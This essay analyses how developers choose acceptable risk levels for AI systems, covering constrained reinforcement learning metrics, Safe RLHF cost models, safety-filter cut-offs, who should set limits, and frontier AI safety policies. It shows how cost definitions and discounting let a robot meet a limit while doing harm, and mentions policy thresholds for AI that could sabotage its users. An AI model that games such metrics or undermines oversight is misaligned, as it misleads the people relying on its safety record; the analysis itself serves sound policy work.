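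In their own method, a learning algorithm chooses a nearby point for the robot to head for, and a separate planner looks for a path there that avoids the obstacles. On two hard versions of the task, it succeeded more than half the time, about 20 times as often as the best rival with a similar safety record. It had some advantages, since it assumed that the obstacles stood still and that the robot knew which objects it could touch. But the result shows that the training method can make a risk limit seem to reduce performance too much. A developer who rejects a limit of zero after trying only a Lagrangian method may be accepting harm that a different design could avoid.

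### Settings that change what a limit means

A developer can also keep the same risk limit and change what counts toward it, most obviously by changing the definition of cost. In one Safety Gym arena, a robot travels to a goal past hazards and a fragile vase, but hitting the vase doesn't count toward the cost. In another, touching a pillar doesn't count. These choices were reasonable for easy practice arenas, but they mean that a robot can break the vase on every run and still have a perfect safety record.

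Ray and colleagues also combined all the dangers in an arena into one cost. A step has a cost of 1 if anything unsafe happens and 0 otherwise, so entering a danger zone counts the same as colliding with a moving object, and doing both at once counts no more than doing either. A limit of 25 could mean 25 collisions or 25 steps in a danger zone. Separate limits for each type of danger would distinguish these cases, but the developer would have to choose several numbers.

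Even with one kind of danger, the total cost doesn't show whether the unsafe steps were scattered or consecutive. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that the usual measure treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones. They propose also measuring the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps. A robot that enters a danger zone 25 separate times for one step each and a robot that stays inside it for 25 steps both have a total cost of 25, but their longest runs are 1 and 25. If the danger zone is a hot surface, the second robot is at much greater risk of damage.

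Discounting can have a larger effect. In Safety Gym, the limit applies to a plain sum over 1,000 steps, so a limit of 25 allows unsafe behaviour in 2.5% of them. Suppose a developer keeps the limit at 25 but applies it to a discounted sum, with a discount factor of 0.99. A robot that is unsafe on every step then has a total cost of

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … ≈ 100

so a robot that is unsafe on a quarter of its steps, spread evenly over the run, has a cost of about 25. It meets the limit with 250 unsafe steps instead of 25. A robot that behaves perfectly for the first 500 steps and is unsafe on all the rest does even better, with a cost of about 0.7.

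Published formulas don't always show which version a developer used. Spoor and colleagues define the limit with discounted costs, as many papers do, but they also test limits of 400 on the running tasks. With one unit of cost per unsafe step and their discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so these limits must apply to the plain sum. OmniSafe also has separate discount factors for reward and cost. Lowering the one for cost makes training give less weight to distant dangers without changing the stated limit.

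The permitted risk also depends on the length of a run. At 10 steps a second, a run of 1,000 steps lasts 100 seconds, so an eight-hour shift contains 288 such runs. A limit of 25 unsafe steps per run therefore allows 7,200 per shift, a figure a factory manager would probably find more alarming. If the developer halves the length of a run and forgets to halve the limit, the permitted rate of unsafe steps doubles.

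Average costs can hide harm done early in training. Ray and colleagues recommend averaging over the whole of training, but they warn that a long run can hide a bad start. For example, a robot with a cost of 100 in the first tenth of training and 10 afterwards has an average of 19, which is below the limit of 25. Spoor and colleagues instead average over the last 5% of training, which shows how safe the final robot is but leaves out any harm it did earlier in training.

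They also average over ten training runs. The PID rule met the limit of 25 on Button with an average of 24.9, but the standard deviation between runs was 8.4, so roughly half of the ten robots probably exceeded the limit. A company would deploy only one of them. If it picked the one with the highest reward, that robot could easily be over the limit, because higher reward tends to come with higher risk. Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train under a stricter limit than the one they need to meet.

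Finally, the developer has to choose the multiplier's starting value. SafePO starts it at 0.001. Spoor and colleagues start it at 1, after rescaling the training signals so that a multiplier of 1 gives reward and cost equal influence. Ramirez and colleagues favour zero, because any other value is a trade-off that the developer has picked by hand, though training can correct it later. But zero is also a trade-off, because it gives harm no weight at the start of training.

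In theory, the multiplier's starting value shouldn't affect the final policy, but OmniSafe's documentation says that in practice it often does. If the starting value or the multiplier's learning rate is too large, the robot may earn little reward, and if they are too small, it may break the limit. Users therefore have to tune these settings to balance reward and safety. Fixed weights need the same tuning, which makes it hard to hold anyone to them. SafePO also updates its multiplier with Adam, a common training algorithm whose steps depend little on the size of the error. At a learning rate of 0.035, the multiplier takes about 29 updates to rise from 0.001 to 1, whether the robot is slightly or far over the limit.

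### Limits inside language models

Developers of language models face the same choices, but in units that are harder to understand. Many use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to score well with it. Because each answer gets a single score, the balance between helpfulness and harm is hidden in people's comparisons. In 2023, Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which collects separate judgements on the two. A reward model learns to score helpfulness, a cost model learns to score harm, and a Lagrange multiplier keeps the average cost within a limit.

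*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, which builds on this work, sets out the standard way to learn such costs. People say which of two answers is less harmful and also label each answer safe or unsafe. If an answer has cost C, the cost model's estimate of the probability that a person would call it safe is

1 / (1 + e^C)

An answer with a cost of −3 has a 95% chance of being called safe. The chance falls to 50% at a cost of zero and to 5% at a cost of 3.

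The limit on average cost is also zero, which still allows harmful answers. If every answer had a cost of −0.1, the language model would meet the limit, although by the cost model's estimate people would call about 48% of the answers unsafe. Very safe answers can also make up for a very harmful one. For example, a chatbot could give nine recipes with a cost of −3 each and one set of instructions for a weapon with a cost of 20, and the average cost would be −0.7, within the limit.

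In a small test with Meta's language model Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary training without a cost limit gave an average cost of −0.57, and Safe RLHF gave −2.97. Both averages are below zero, so a developer could have truthfully said that either version met a limit of zero. But Safe RLHF clearly made the model safer. An AI judge preferred the Safe RLHF version's answers on harmlessness in 76.5% of comparisons, against 60.7% for the ordinary version.

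The learned cost may also be wrong. The researchers applied Safe RLHF's method of learning costs to six robot tasks for which they knew the true cost. The robots exceeded the limit on true cost in five of the tasks, by 12% to 35%. On the Goal task, the learned cost was 0.12, close to its limit of zero, while the true cost was 27 against a limit of 20.

According to the paper, this happens because comparisons teach a cost model which run is worse, but not by how much. Real costs often have a long tail, because a robot that hits one obstacle tends to get into further trouble. The learned costs were distributed more symmetrically, so they underestimated the average. Ordinary accuracy tests didn't expose this. On Button, the standard cost model judged 82% of runs correctly, slightly more than the paper's own model at 80%, but the robot trained with the standard model exceeded the limit by 27%.

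The proposed remedy is to add a margin, so that training pushes the cost of unsafe runs above a higher number, initially 1, instead of above 0. On Goal, the full method brought the true cost down to 18.5 and lowered the reward by only about 4%. A margin of 2 made the robot too cautious, and a margin of 0.1 did little. The margin therefore affects how much harm the trained robot does, although few people would recognise it as a safety limit.

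The researchers could see that 1 was a good choice because they had the true costs. A developer of language models has to rely on people's labels instead. The method can use new labels to adjust the margin during training. But in the robot tests, a program produced these labels from the true costs, so they lacked the mistakes and disagreements of real people. It is still unclear how well the margin works for harm that people judge differently.

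### Where to set a safety filter

Many AI services also use a safety classifier, a separate model that scores each request or answer for how harmful it seems. The service blocks everything that scores above a cut-off. A lower cut-off blocks more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose. As an illustration, an invented service might get a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful.

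| Cut-off | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests let through | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 400 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 850 | 150 | 5,000 |
| 0.2 | 950 | 50 | 40,000 |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.5 blocks 18 more legitimate requests for each additional harmful one. Lowering it further to 0.2 blocks 350 more for each additional harmful one. Whether either step is worthwhile depends on the harm. Even 18 may be too many to stop an insult, while 350 could be well worth it to stop help with biological weapons. A developer who uses one cut-off for every kind of harm ignores this difference.

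A cut-off of 0.5 has no special meaning here, although it may look like a neutral choice. Only about 15% of the 5,850 requests it blocks are harmful, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that a request is as likely to be harmful as not. The cut-off also doesn't set a risk limit. If harmful requests rise tenfold and are otherwise similar, the service lets through 1,500 harmful requests a day instead of 150 at the same cut-off. A new version of the classifier may also give different scores to the same requests, which would change the level of risk even if the developer kept the old cut-off.

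Mapping the whole trade-off curve takes much less computation for a classifier than for a training setting. Spoor and colleagues needed 250 training runs per task to map a curve for a robot, or about 5,750 hours on a single processor core. The developer of a classifier can score a set of labelled requests once and then count the errors at every cut-off, and so can reasonably be expected to know the trade-off around the chosen cut-off.

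### What a developer would have to publish

To make the choice of risk visible, a developer has to state the limit in units that an outsider can count. Instead of "average cost at most 25", a robot's developer could write "at most 25 unsafe steps in a run of 1,000, without discounting, where a step is unsafe if the robot touches a person or enters a marked area". The developer should also list the known dangers that don't count, such as the vase. For a language model, the developer should state the limit as the share of answers that people judge unsafe, for each kind of harm and on a described set of requests, because outsiders can't interpret a cost model's score.

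The harm measured in testing matters as much as the limit. Outsiders need to know how much harm the deployed system caused in tests on new data, how much this varied between runs, and how bad the worst runs were. A developer who used a penalty weight instead of a limit can report the same figures. If the system learned in the real world, the developer should report the harm it caused during training separately from the harm caused by the finished system.

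To judge whether the limit was a sensible choice, people also need to see at least part of the trade-off curve. A full curve would be far too expensive for a large language model, but results at one stricter and one looser limit would show roughly how much performance the developer gave up for the last reduction in harm. The developer of the robots with a uniform limit of 20 would then have to explain why the robots should break a speed limit four times as often for at most 7% more reward.

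The record of changes may be the most revealing document. If a developer changed the penalty, the definition of cost or a cut-off after seeing test results, outsiders should know what changed and how the level of harm moved. A log of every setting would be unreadable, so the developer could report only changes that moved the measured harm by more than a stated amount, whatever their purpose. Under this rule, the developer would have to report that a programmer halved the drone's crash penalty to improve deliveries, even if nobody had thought of the penalty as a safety setting.

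Developers can reasonably keep some details of a filter secret, because attackers could use its exact cut-off, or examples of the requests that get past it, to plan their way around it. But a developer can publish the share of harmful and legitimate requests that the filter blocks without revealing those details, and can give the details to an outside assessor. Without published figures, other people can't easily tell that anyone has made a choice about risk, though publishing them doesn't settle whether engineers should be making that choice at all.

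## Who should choose the acceptable level of risk?

Engineers often end up choosing how much risk a system carries because somebody has to enter a number and that job falls to them. Measuring a risk already involves judgements about which errors matter, so engineers would still make some of these judgements even if someone with more authority decided whether the risk was acceptable. Everyone who might take over that decision also lacks something, such as technical knowledge, a reason to be careful or the consent of the people at risk.

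### Why technical cut-offs carry values

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid such judgements. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from evidence. For an engineer who has to certify that a drone's daily chance of a crash is below 1%, it runs as follows:

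1. To certify the drone, the engineer has to accept the hypothesis that its risk is below 1%.
2. No amount of testing proves this, so the engineer may be wrong.
3. The engineer therefore has to decide how much evidence is enough.
4. How much is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. How bad a mistake would be is a question of values.

So the engineer makes a value judgement in certifying the drone. Rudner's own examples were a drug that might contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient and a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. People would want much stronger evidence that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound.

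The fourth premise can be made exact. Let p be the probability that the drone is unsafe, H the loss from flying an unsafe drone and D the loss from grounding a safe one. Flying has the smaller expected loss if pH is less than (1 − p)D, which means

p < D / (D + H)

If flying an unsafe drone is 99 times as bad as grounding a safe one, the engineer should fly the drone only if the probability that it is unsafe is below 1%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

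In practice, the judgement is usually implicit in a test procedure. Suppose engineers test each drone for 1,000 days and certify those that crash no more than a set number of times. Some drones have a true daily crash risk of 2%, which is over the limit, and others have a risk of 0.5%.

| Crashes allowed in 1,000 days | Chance of certifying a 2% drone | Chance of rejecting a 0.5% drone |
|---|---|---|
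| 7 | Under 0.1% | 13% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 14 | 10% | Under 0.1% |

With ten, the two errors are about equally likely, which is a reason to choose it only if they are also about equally bad. People who live under the flight path would probably prefer seven.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended the argument to choices scientists make well before the final verdict, using studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers in different years counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were borderline. A pathologist who counts borderline cases as tumours is less likely to miss a real danger and more likely to raise a false alarm. Drone engineers face the same choice when they decide whether a hard landing that cracks a rotor counts as a crash.

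### Whether experts can report the odds and stop there

The best-known reply came from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who denied the first premise in 1956. Scientists needn't accept or reject a hypothesis, he argued, because they can report its probability and let other people act on it. They often don't know how others will use their results. For example, a doctor and a vet might need different levels of certainty that the same batch of vaccine is safe. On this view, the drone engineer should report a 4% chance that the risk exceeds 1% and let someone else decide on the certificate.

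Rudner had anticipated this reply. To report that the probability is 4%, the engineer has to accept that 4% is right, which also requires deciding how much evidence is enough. The engineer could report a range instead, but would then have to decide how wide to make it. Rudner's point seems correct, but the reply still has some value. Choosing between a 90% and a 95% range usually affects the final decision much less than choosing whether to fly, so each step towards fuller reporting leaves the engineer with less power over that decision.

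A Pareto frontier partly does what Jeffrey wanted, because the engineers don't have to say how many deliveries a crash is worth. But a frontier usually shows only a single estimate for each setting. Suppose the estimated risks of 0.5% for setting B and 0.9% for setting C come from five and nine crashes, each in 1,000 test days. The 95% confidence intervals then run from about 0.2% to 1.2% for B and from 0.4% to 1.7% for C. Without the intervals, an operator may reject C as riskier and not realise that the tests barely distinguish the two settings. The chart also depends on what the engineers counted as a crash and which settings they tested.

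Engineers could draw the frontier several times, with different definitions and error ranges, but if they did this for every choice they made, nobody could read the result. They have to select the choices that matter most, which is partly a value judgement. So drawing a frontier lets someone else make the largest value judgement, but engineers still make many smaller ones. A sensible rule is that engineers should disclose any choice that would change which option looks best.

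### The candidates

Someone still has to make the largest judgement, and there are at least five candidates.

| Who chooses | Knowledge | Incentives | Accountability | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Know the system best, but not always the people it could hurt | Deadlines and loyalty to an employer | Mostly to managers | None from outsiders |
| The company | Knows the costs and test results | Earns the profit and bears only part of the harm | To shareholders, and to courts after an accident | Some from staff and customers |
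| A regulator | Sees many companies, but each system only from outside | Fears visible accidents, and may be lobbied | To legislators and courts | Indirect, through elections |
| People exposed | Know what the harm would mean for them | Bear the harm, often for little benefit | To themselves | Direct, but rarely unanimous |
| The user at run time | Knows the task and how urgent it is | Gets the benefit and may pass on the risk | Hardly any beforehand | Covers only the user's own risk |

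The main argument for letting the company choose is that it has the best information. But it is likely to judge risk by the danger to itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard technique called risk-bearing capacity, which measures how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. A large company can survive accidents that kill other people, so this technique may permit far too much risk. Outsiders also find it hard to check how a company has decided what risk to accept. None of the twelve AI developers assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) documents how it sets its tolerance for risk.

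Regulators, by contrast, can be too strict, because an official who approves a drone that kills someone can expect an inquiry, while nobody investigates the late deliveries of medicine caused by a refusal. Before an accident, though, there may be no rules. Behrens and Özcan point out in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that the United States adopted safety rules for federally owned dams only in 1978, after several had failed.

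Letting the people exposed to the risk choose has the strongest moral appeal, but it is hard to arrange. A veto for everyone under the flight path would let one resident ground the drone, while a majority vote could let a thousand customers outvote the ten people whose roofs it flies over. Some of those exposed may be children, or people who haven't moved to the area yet. In practice, consent has to come through representatives or compensation, neither of which is quite the same as people agreeing to the risk themselves.

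Users should choose the level of risk when the risk is their own, as patients do when they decide between two treatments. A passenger who tells a self-driving car to hurry is also choosing a level of risk for pedestrians. A system with an adjustable trade-off could let its users make it more cautious than the default at any time, and less cautious only where they alone would be hurt. Developers of general-purpose AI models could rarely let users make the model less cautious, because some users are the source of the danger.

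### What 166 experts thought

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked specialists who should set thresholds for advanced AI. They invited 379 people, mostly from an expert network run by the OECD (an organisation of mainly wealthy countries), and 166 (43.8%) took part. This was one of 13 questions, which together contained 98 statements that participants could rate from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

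| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A panel of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Of the 98 statements, the experts gave the lowest rating to the idea that companies should decide alone. Their other answers make the reasons fairly clear. They agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44). They gave the highest rating to the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56).

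A panel is easy to agree with because it includes everyone, but the statement didn't specify whose view would prevail if its members disagreed. The experts' ratings of who should provide input give some idea of their priorities. Academic and research institutions came first (1.43), followed by civil society (1.28), intergovernmental organisations (1.19), AI companies (1.12), the people most affected (1.04) and the general public (0.66). The experts gave the people who would bear the risk a lower rating than the companies that create it. Some commented that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason to let experts estimate a risk, but a weaker reason to let them decide whether it is worth taking.

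Participants from the private sector agreed less than the others that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33). They were neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while other participants leaned towards it (0.70). These differences fit the worry about incentives, although people in industry may also know more about the practical difficulties.

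Schuett and colleagues also analysed a public consultation with six open questions, such as how governments or companies could identify specific thresholds. It drew only 45 participants, at least three of whom had also taken the expert survey, so it can't represent the public. Twelve participants stressed expert assessment as a way to set thresholds, and eight public consultation. Thirteen discussed thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm, but some doubted these would work because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

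### Where a number could come from

Whoever decides could base the figure on the risks that people already tolerate. The engineer Chauncey Starr did this in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), comparing the death rates of activities such as flying, driving and hunting with estimates of their benefits. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones with the same benefit, and that the acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be about eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

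Starr's method relies on what people do instead of what they say, but it assumes they know the risks and have a real choice. Someone who drives to work because there is no bus hasn't shown that the death rate on the roads is acceptable. Schuett and colleagues' experts were neutral about basing AI risk thresholds on such everyday behaviour (−0.02).

Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked people directly about acceptable risk in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). Their 76 participants, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses, judged 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, nuclear power and vaccinations. They thought most were currently too risky, which undermines the assumption that society has already settled on levels of risk it finds acceptable. But, as Starr had argued, they were willing to accept more risk from activities with greater benefits. Stated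 attitudes have their own weakness, because people may ask for safety more readily when the question doesn't mention what they would have to give up for it.

In cost-benefit analysis, the analyst puts a value on each harm and benefit, finds the option with the highest net benefit and treats its risk as acceptable. The acceptable level therefore changes with the available options, as it did for the drone with four settings. A regulator who turns the result into a permanent limit has to keep checking whether better options have appeared. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to highly uncertain, safety-critical settings because it can't easily account for harms that nobody can quantify.

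The remaining method is to copy a number from another industry. A popular choice is the American aviation regulator's limit, quoted by Koessler and colleagues, of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. Aviation authorities reached this limit by rough arithmetic from past accidents, rather than by measuring how much society values air passengers' lives. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. The authorities assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible system failures that could destroy it, so they divided by 100 to get one in a billion for each failure.

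Aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour applies to each type of failure and is based on an accident rate that people already tolerated. Because the limit is per hour, it allows more catastrophes as use grows. If people use a chatbot for a billion hours a week, the same limit would allow an average of one catastrophe a week. An AI catastrophe could also be much larger than the loss of one aircraft, which is what counts as a catastrophe in aviation.

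The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed gave lukewarm and nearly equal support to basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They also agreed that thresholds from elsewhere may not apply to AI (0.82). At the AI Action Summit in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought AI developers together with people from nuclear power and aviation. Some participants said that AI is too new and general for such thresholds, and others replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed its thresholds.

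A variation on copying is to require that a new system be no more dangerous than existing ones. European transport regulation includes such a principle, known by its French initials, GAMAB. Ziosi and colleagues warn that AI companies measure added risk against many baselines, including their competitors' models, so total risk can rise unnoticed. For example, if each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original baseline.

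### How other industries set their limits

Behrens and Özcan compared the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries. In all four, a government agency commonly decides what is acceptable, and companies must show that they comply. The agencies express their decisions in different ways.

| Industry | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, United States | Numerical limits | Core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and a large radioactive release below 1 in a million |
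| Nuclear, France | Numerical limits and other measures | Reactor failure below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| Nuclear, Britain | Reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable | A case-by-case argument from each operator |
| Food | Limits on exposure, plus rules for production | Maximum pesticide residues and acceptable daily intakes |
| Drugs | Benefits must outweigh risks | Clinical trials, then monitoring after approval |
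| Aviation, United States | Numerical limits, plus design and maintenance rules | Critical system failures below 1 in a billion flight hours |

Countries disagree about the acceptable level of risk even for the same technology. A country with 100 reactors that only just meet the American limit on core damage should expect one such accident a century. At the French figure, it should expect one every thousand years. The physics is much the same in both countries, so the gap must partly reflect different judgements about how much safety is worth.

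The contrast between food and drugs is more useful for choosing between a limit and a trade-off. A pesticide residue does nothing for the person who eats it, so regulators set a ceiling. Toxicologists usually start from the highest dose that did not harm animals and divide it by 100 as a safety margin. A drug may cure the same person who bears its side effects, so regulators weigh the benefit against the harm. They can approve a cancer drug with side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill. Denmark's medicines agency uses a benefit–risk ratio and can revise its assessment as reports of side effects come in.

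Aviation regulators vary in how strictly they rely on numbers. Australia's regulator relies more on individual safety cases, in which an operator argues that its own risks are acceptable. Behrens and Özcan say this lets the regulator accommodate new technologies such as drones quickly. However, it leaves outsiders with no single figure to check.

### What risk the public would accept from AI

Few surveys ask the public to put a number on acceptable risk. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes an exception, an Australian survey of 933 people. Of the respondents, 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, and 80% would support delaying advanced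 AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

The aviation question is about a limit and doesn't mention what people would have to give up to meet it. The other two involve a trade, and people's answers are less absolute. If half reject a 1% risk, up to half might accept it for a large enough benefit, even though 1% is far higher than the risk of a flight. People who support the delay don't necessarily accept the 0.5% risk that remains. To learn how people trade risk against benefit, researchers would have to vary the size of both.

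The comparison in Noetel's title also needs care because it depends on forecasts that nobody can test against past catastrophes. Aviation kills about 150 people a year, so a risk 4,000 times as great would mean an average of 600,000 deaths a year. That figure expresses experts' estimates of the chance of one vast disaster as a steady annual toll, which makes the two risks comparable.

American polls measure support for rules, not the level of risk people would accept. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published in September, found that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. The AI Policy Institute (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and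 to a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that 64% favoured an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe.

Taken literally, that last result would mean zero risk and a permanent pause, since no technology is ever proven safe. Most respondents probably did not mean this. In a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits. Concrete scenarios may give more usable answers. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI (2026)* described a plausible future use of AI in resolving legal conflicts. Respondents rated it as a medium risk (3.02 out of 5 for severity) and then explained the trade-offs behind their answers.

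Together, the polls are good evidence that people don't want AI companies to choose the level of risk alone, but they are little help in deciding what that level should be.

### Two developers and everyone else

Competition may lead even a company with careful managers to choose a looser limit than it would like. Suppose two AI developers must each limit the yearly chance that their model causes a serious accident to either 1% or 3%. If they choose the same limit, each earns $100 million. If only one chooses 3%, it releases its models sooner and takes $30 million of business from the other. An accident at either company costs each company $1 billion, because customers lose trust in the whole industry. Each percentage point of risk at either company therefore costs each of them $10 million a year on average.

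| | Other developer chooses 1% | Other developer chooses 3% |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose 1%** | You earn 80, they earn 80 | You earn 30, they earn 90 |
| **You choose 3%** | You earn 90, they earn 30 | You earn 40, they earn 40 |

Profits are in millions of dollars, after subtracting the average cost of accidents. Whatever the other developer does, you earn 10 more with the looser limit. The same is true for them, so you both choose 3% and earn 40 each, although you would each earn 80 if you both chose 1%. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if neither developer is reckless or mistaken about the risk.

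Moving from a 1% limit to a 3% limit costs a developer $20 million in expected accidents, so both developers would stay at 1% if they stood to gain less than $20 million of business by moving. They are most likely to loosen their limits where being first matters most.

Suppose that each accident also does $5 billion of harm to people outside the two companies, and that each developer could meet a third limit of 0.2% by spending another $20 million a year on testing. As before, each step to a looser limit than the competitor's wins $30 million. Each developer still prefers 3%, whatever the other does.

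| Limit at both developers | Profit of both together | Harm to outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 80 | 300 | −220 |
| 1% | 160 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.2% | 152 | 20 | 132 |

If the developers could make a binding agreement, they would choose 1%, because the testing needed to go lower would cost them more than it saved them. A limit of 0.2% is much better for society as a whole. Competition accounts for the gap between 3% and 1%, and harm to outsiders accounts for the gap between 1% and 0.2%. An industry agreement could therefore cut the risk from 3% to 1% and still leave it five times as high as it should be.

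Showing the developers a trade-off curve wouldn't help if the curve measured only their own profits and losses. Making each developer pay for the harm its accidents do to outsiders would help a good deal. With these numbers, both would then choose a limit of 1%. They wouldn't tighten it to 0.2%, because a developer that loosened its limit from 0.2% to 1% would still take business from the other. Liability also works only if the developer can pay, since one that goes bankrupt after a $5 billion accident in effect passes the cost on to others.

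A common limit of 0.2% set by a regulator would close both gaps. This is the best argument for letting a regulator set the outer limit, even if the companies know more about their models. The regulator would still need the companies' test results, and the people exposed should have a say in which harms count and how much. Below the limit, companies could make their own trade-offs but would have a duty to keep reducing risk, as in the British framework. Schuett and colleagues' experts supported both such a limit (1.25) and such a duty (0.90). But they were evenly balanced on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release (0.00), mainly because current risk estimates are unreliable.

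A regulator's limit also applies only in its own country. If one of the two developers must meet the 0.2% limit and the other stays at 3%, the first loses $12 million a year and the second earns $128 million. Outsiders suffer $160 million of harm, about half of what they would suffer with both developers at 3%. A limit in one country is therefore still worthwhile for the world in this example, but that country may lose its developer, and the developer will certainly use that risk to argue against the limit.

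## What frontier AI risk policies show about limits in practice

Most of the limits on today's AI models come from the companies that build them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy.

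The Seoul promise was about levels of risk, but the policies developers wrote mostly limit something other than risk levels. Developers have also revised these policies often.

### What four companies limit

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

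| Company | Version | Areas of risk | What calls for stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | What models can do, how much people rely on them, and the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | A "high" or "critical" level of ability |
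| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | Misuse, and misalignment together with AI research | Critical capability levels |
| Meta | 2, April 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Abilities that could lead to specific catastrophic outcomes |

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. OpenAI's policy is the oldest of the four, but OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the policy "remains the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks.

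For OpenAI, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but the framework doesn't state what probability of such harm is acceptable. A model with high ability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and one with critical ability also needs them during development. An internal safety group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leaders decide, overseen by a board committee. Changes to the framework go through the same process.

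Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has four thresholds. The first covers models that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make known chemical or biological weapons. The second covers models that could replace the few experts able to design new ones. The third covers AI systems that could plausibly sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the fourth covers AI that dramatically speeds up research.

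For each threshold, Anthropic lists the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its competitors do and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. For new kinds of weapon, it plans to apply at least its current protections to more uses of its models and to advise policymakers. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding, because each developer should make a strong argument that even a well-funded team couldn't steal the model or get dangerous help from it. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

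When a model crosses one of these thresholds, Anthropic must do specified work and publish a report, but it doesn't have to stop. It promises to delay a highly capable model until the risks are contained, but only if Anthropic has a clear lead or every competitor with such a model can already show strong safety measures. Anthropic makes no such promise for a close race against a developer with weak safeguards, as in the two-developer game. It does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

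Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy and consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The company must also publish each new version by the day it takes effect and log the differences.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and why. The chief executive and a designated officer make that judgement. The policy sets capability thresholds and weighs risk against benefit within them, which makes it a little like the British framework for industrial risk. But in Britain a regulator sets the upper limit, and no ordinary benefit can justify exceeding it.

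### Why abilities stand in for risk

A developer can test in a few weeks whether a model knows how to grow a dangerous virus, but it has no way to test how often the model will contribute to a catastrophe that has never happened. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended deriving capability thresholds from a risk threshold, though most companies have published only the capability thresholds.

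*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could state the risk it tolerates and translate this into pairs of measurable indicators. In each pair, a key risk indicator measures danger, such as the model's score on a test of laboratory skills, and a key control indicator measures protection, such as the share of misuse that the safeguards stop. Whenever the risk indicator passes a set value, the control indicator has to be high enough to keep the risk within the tolerance.

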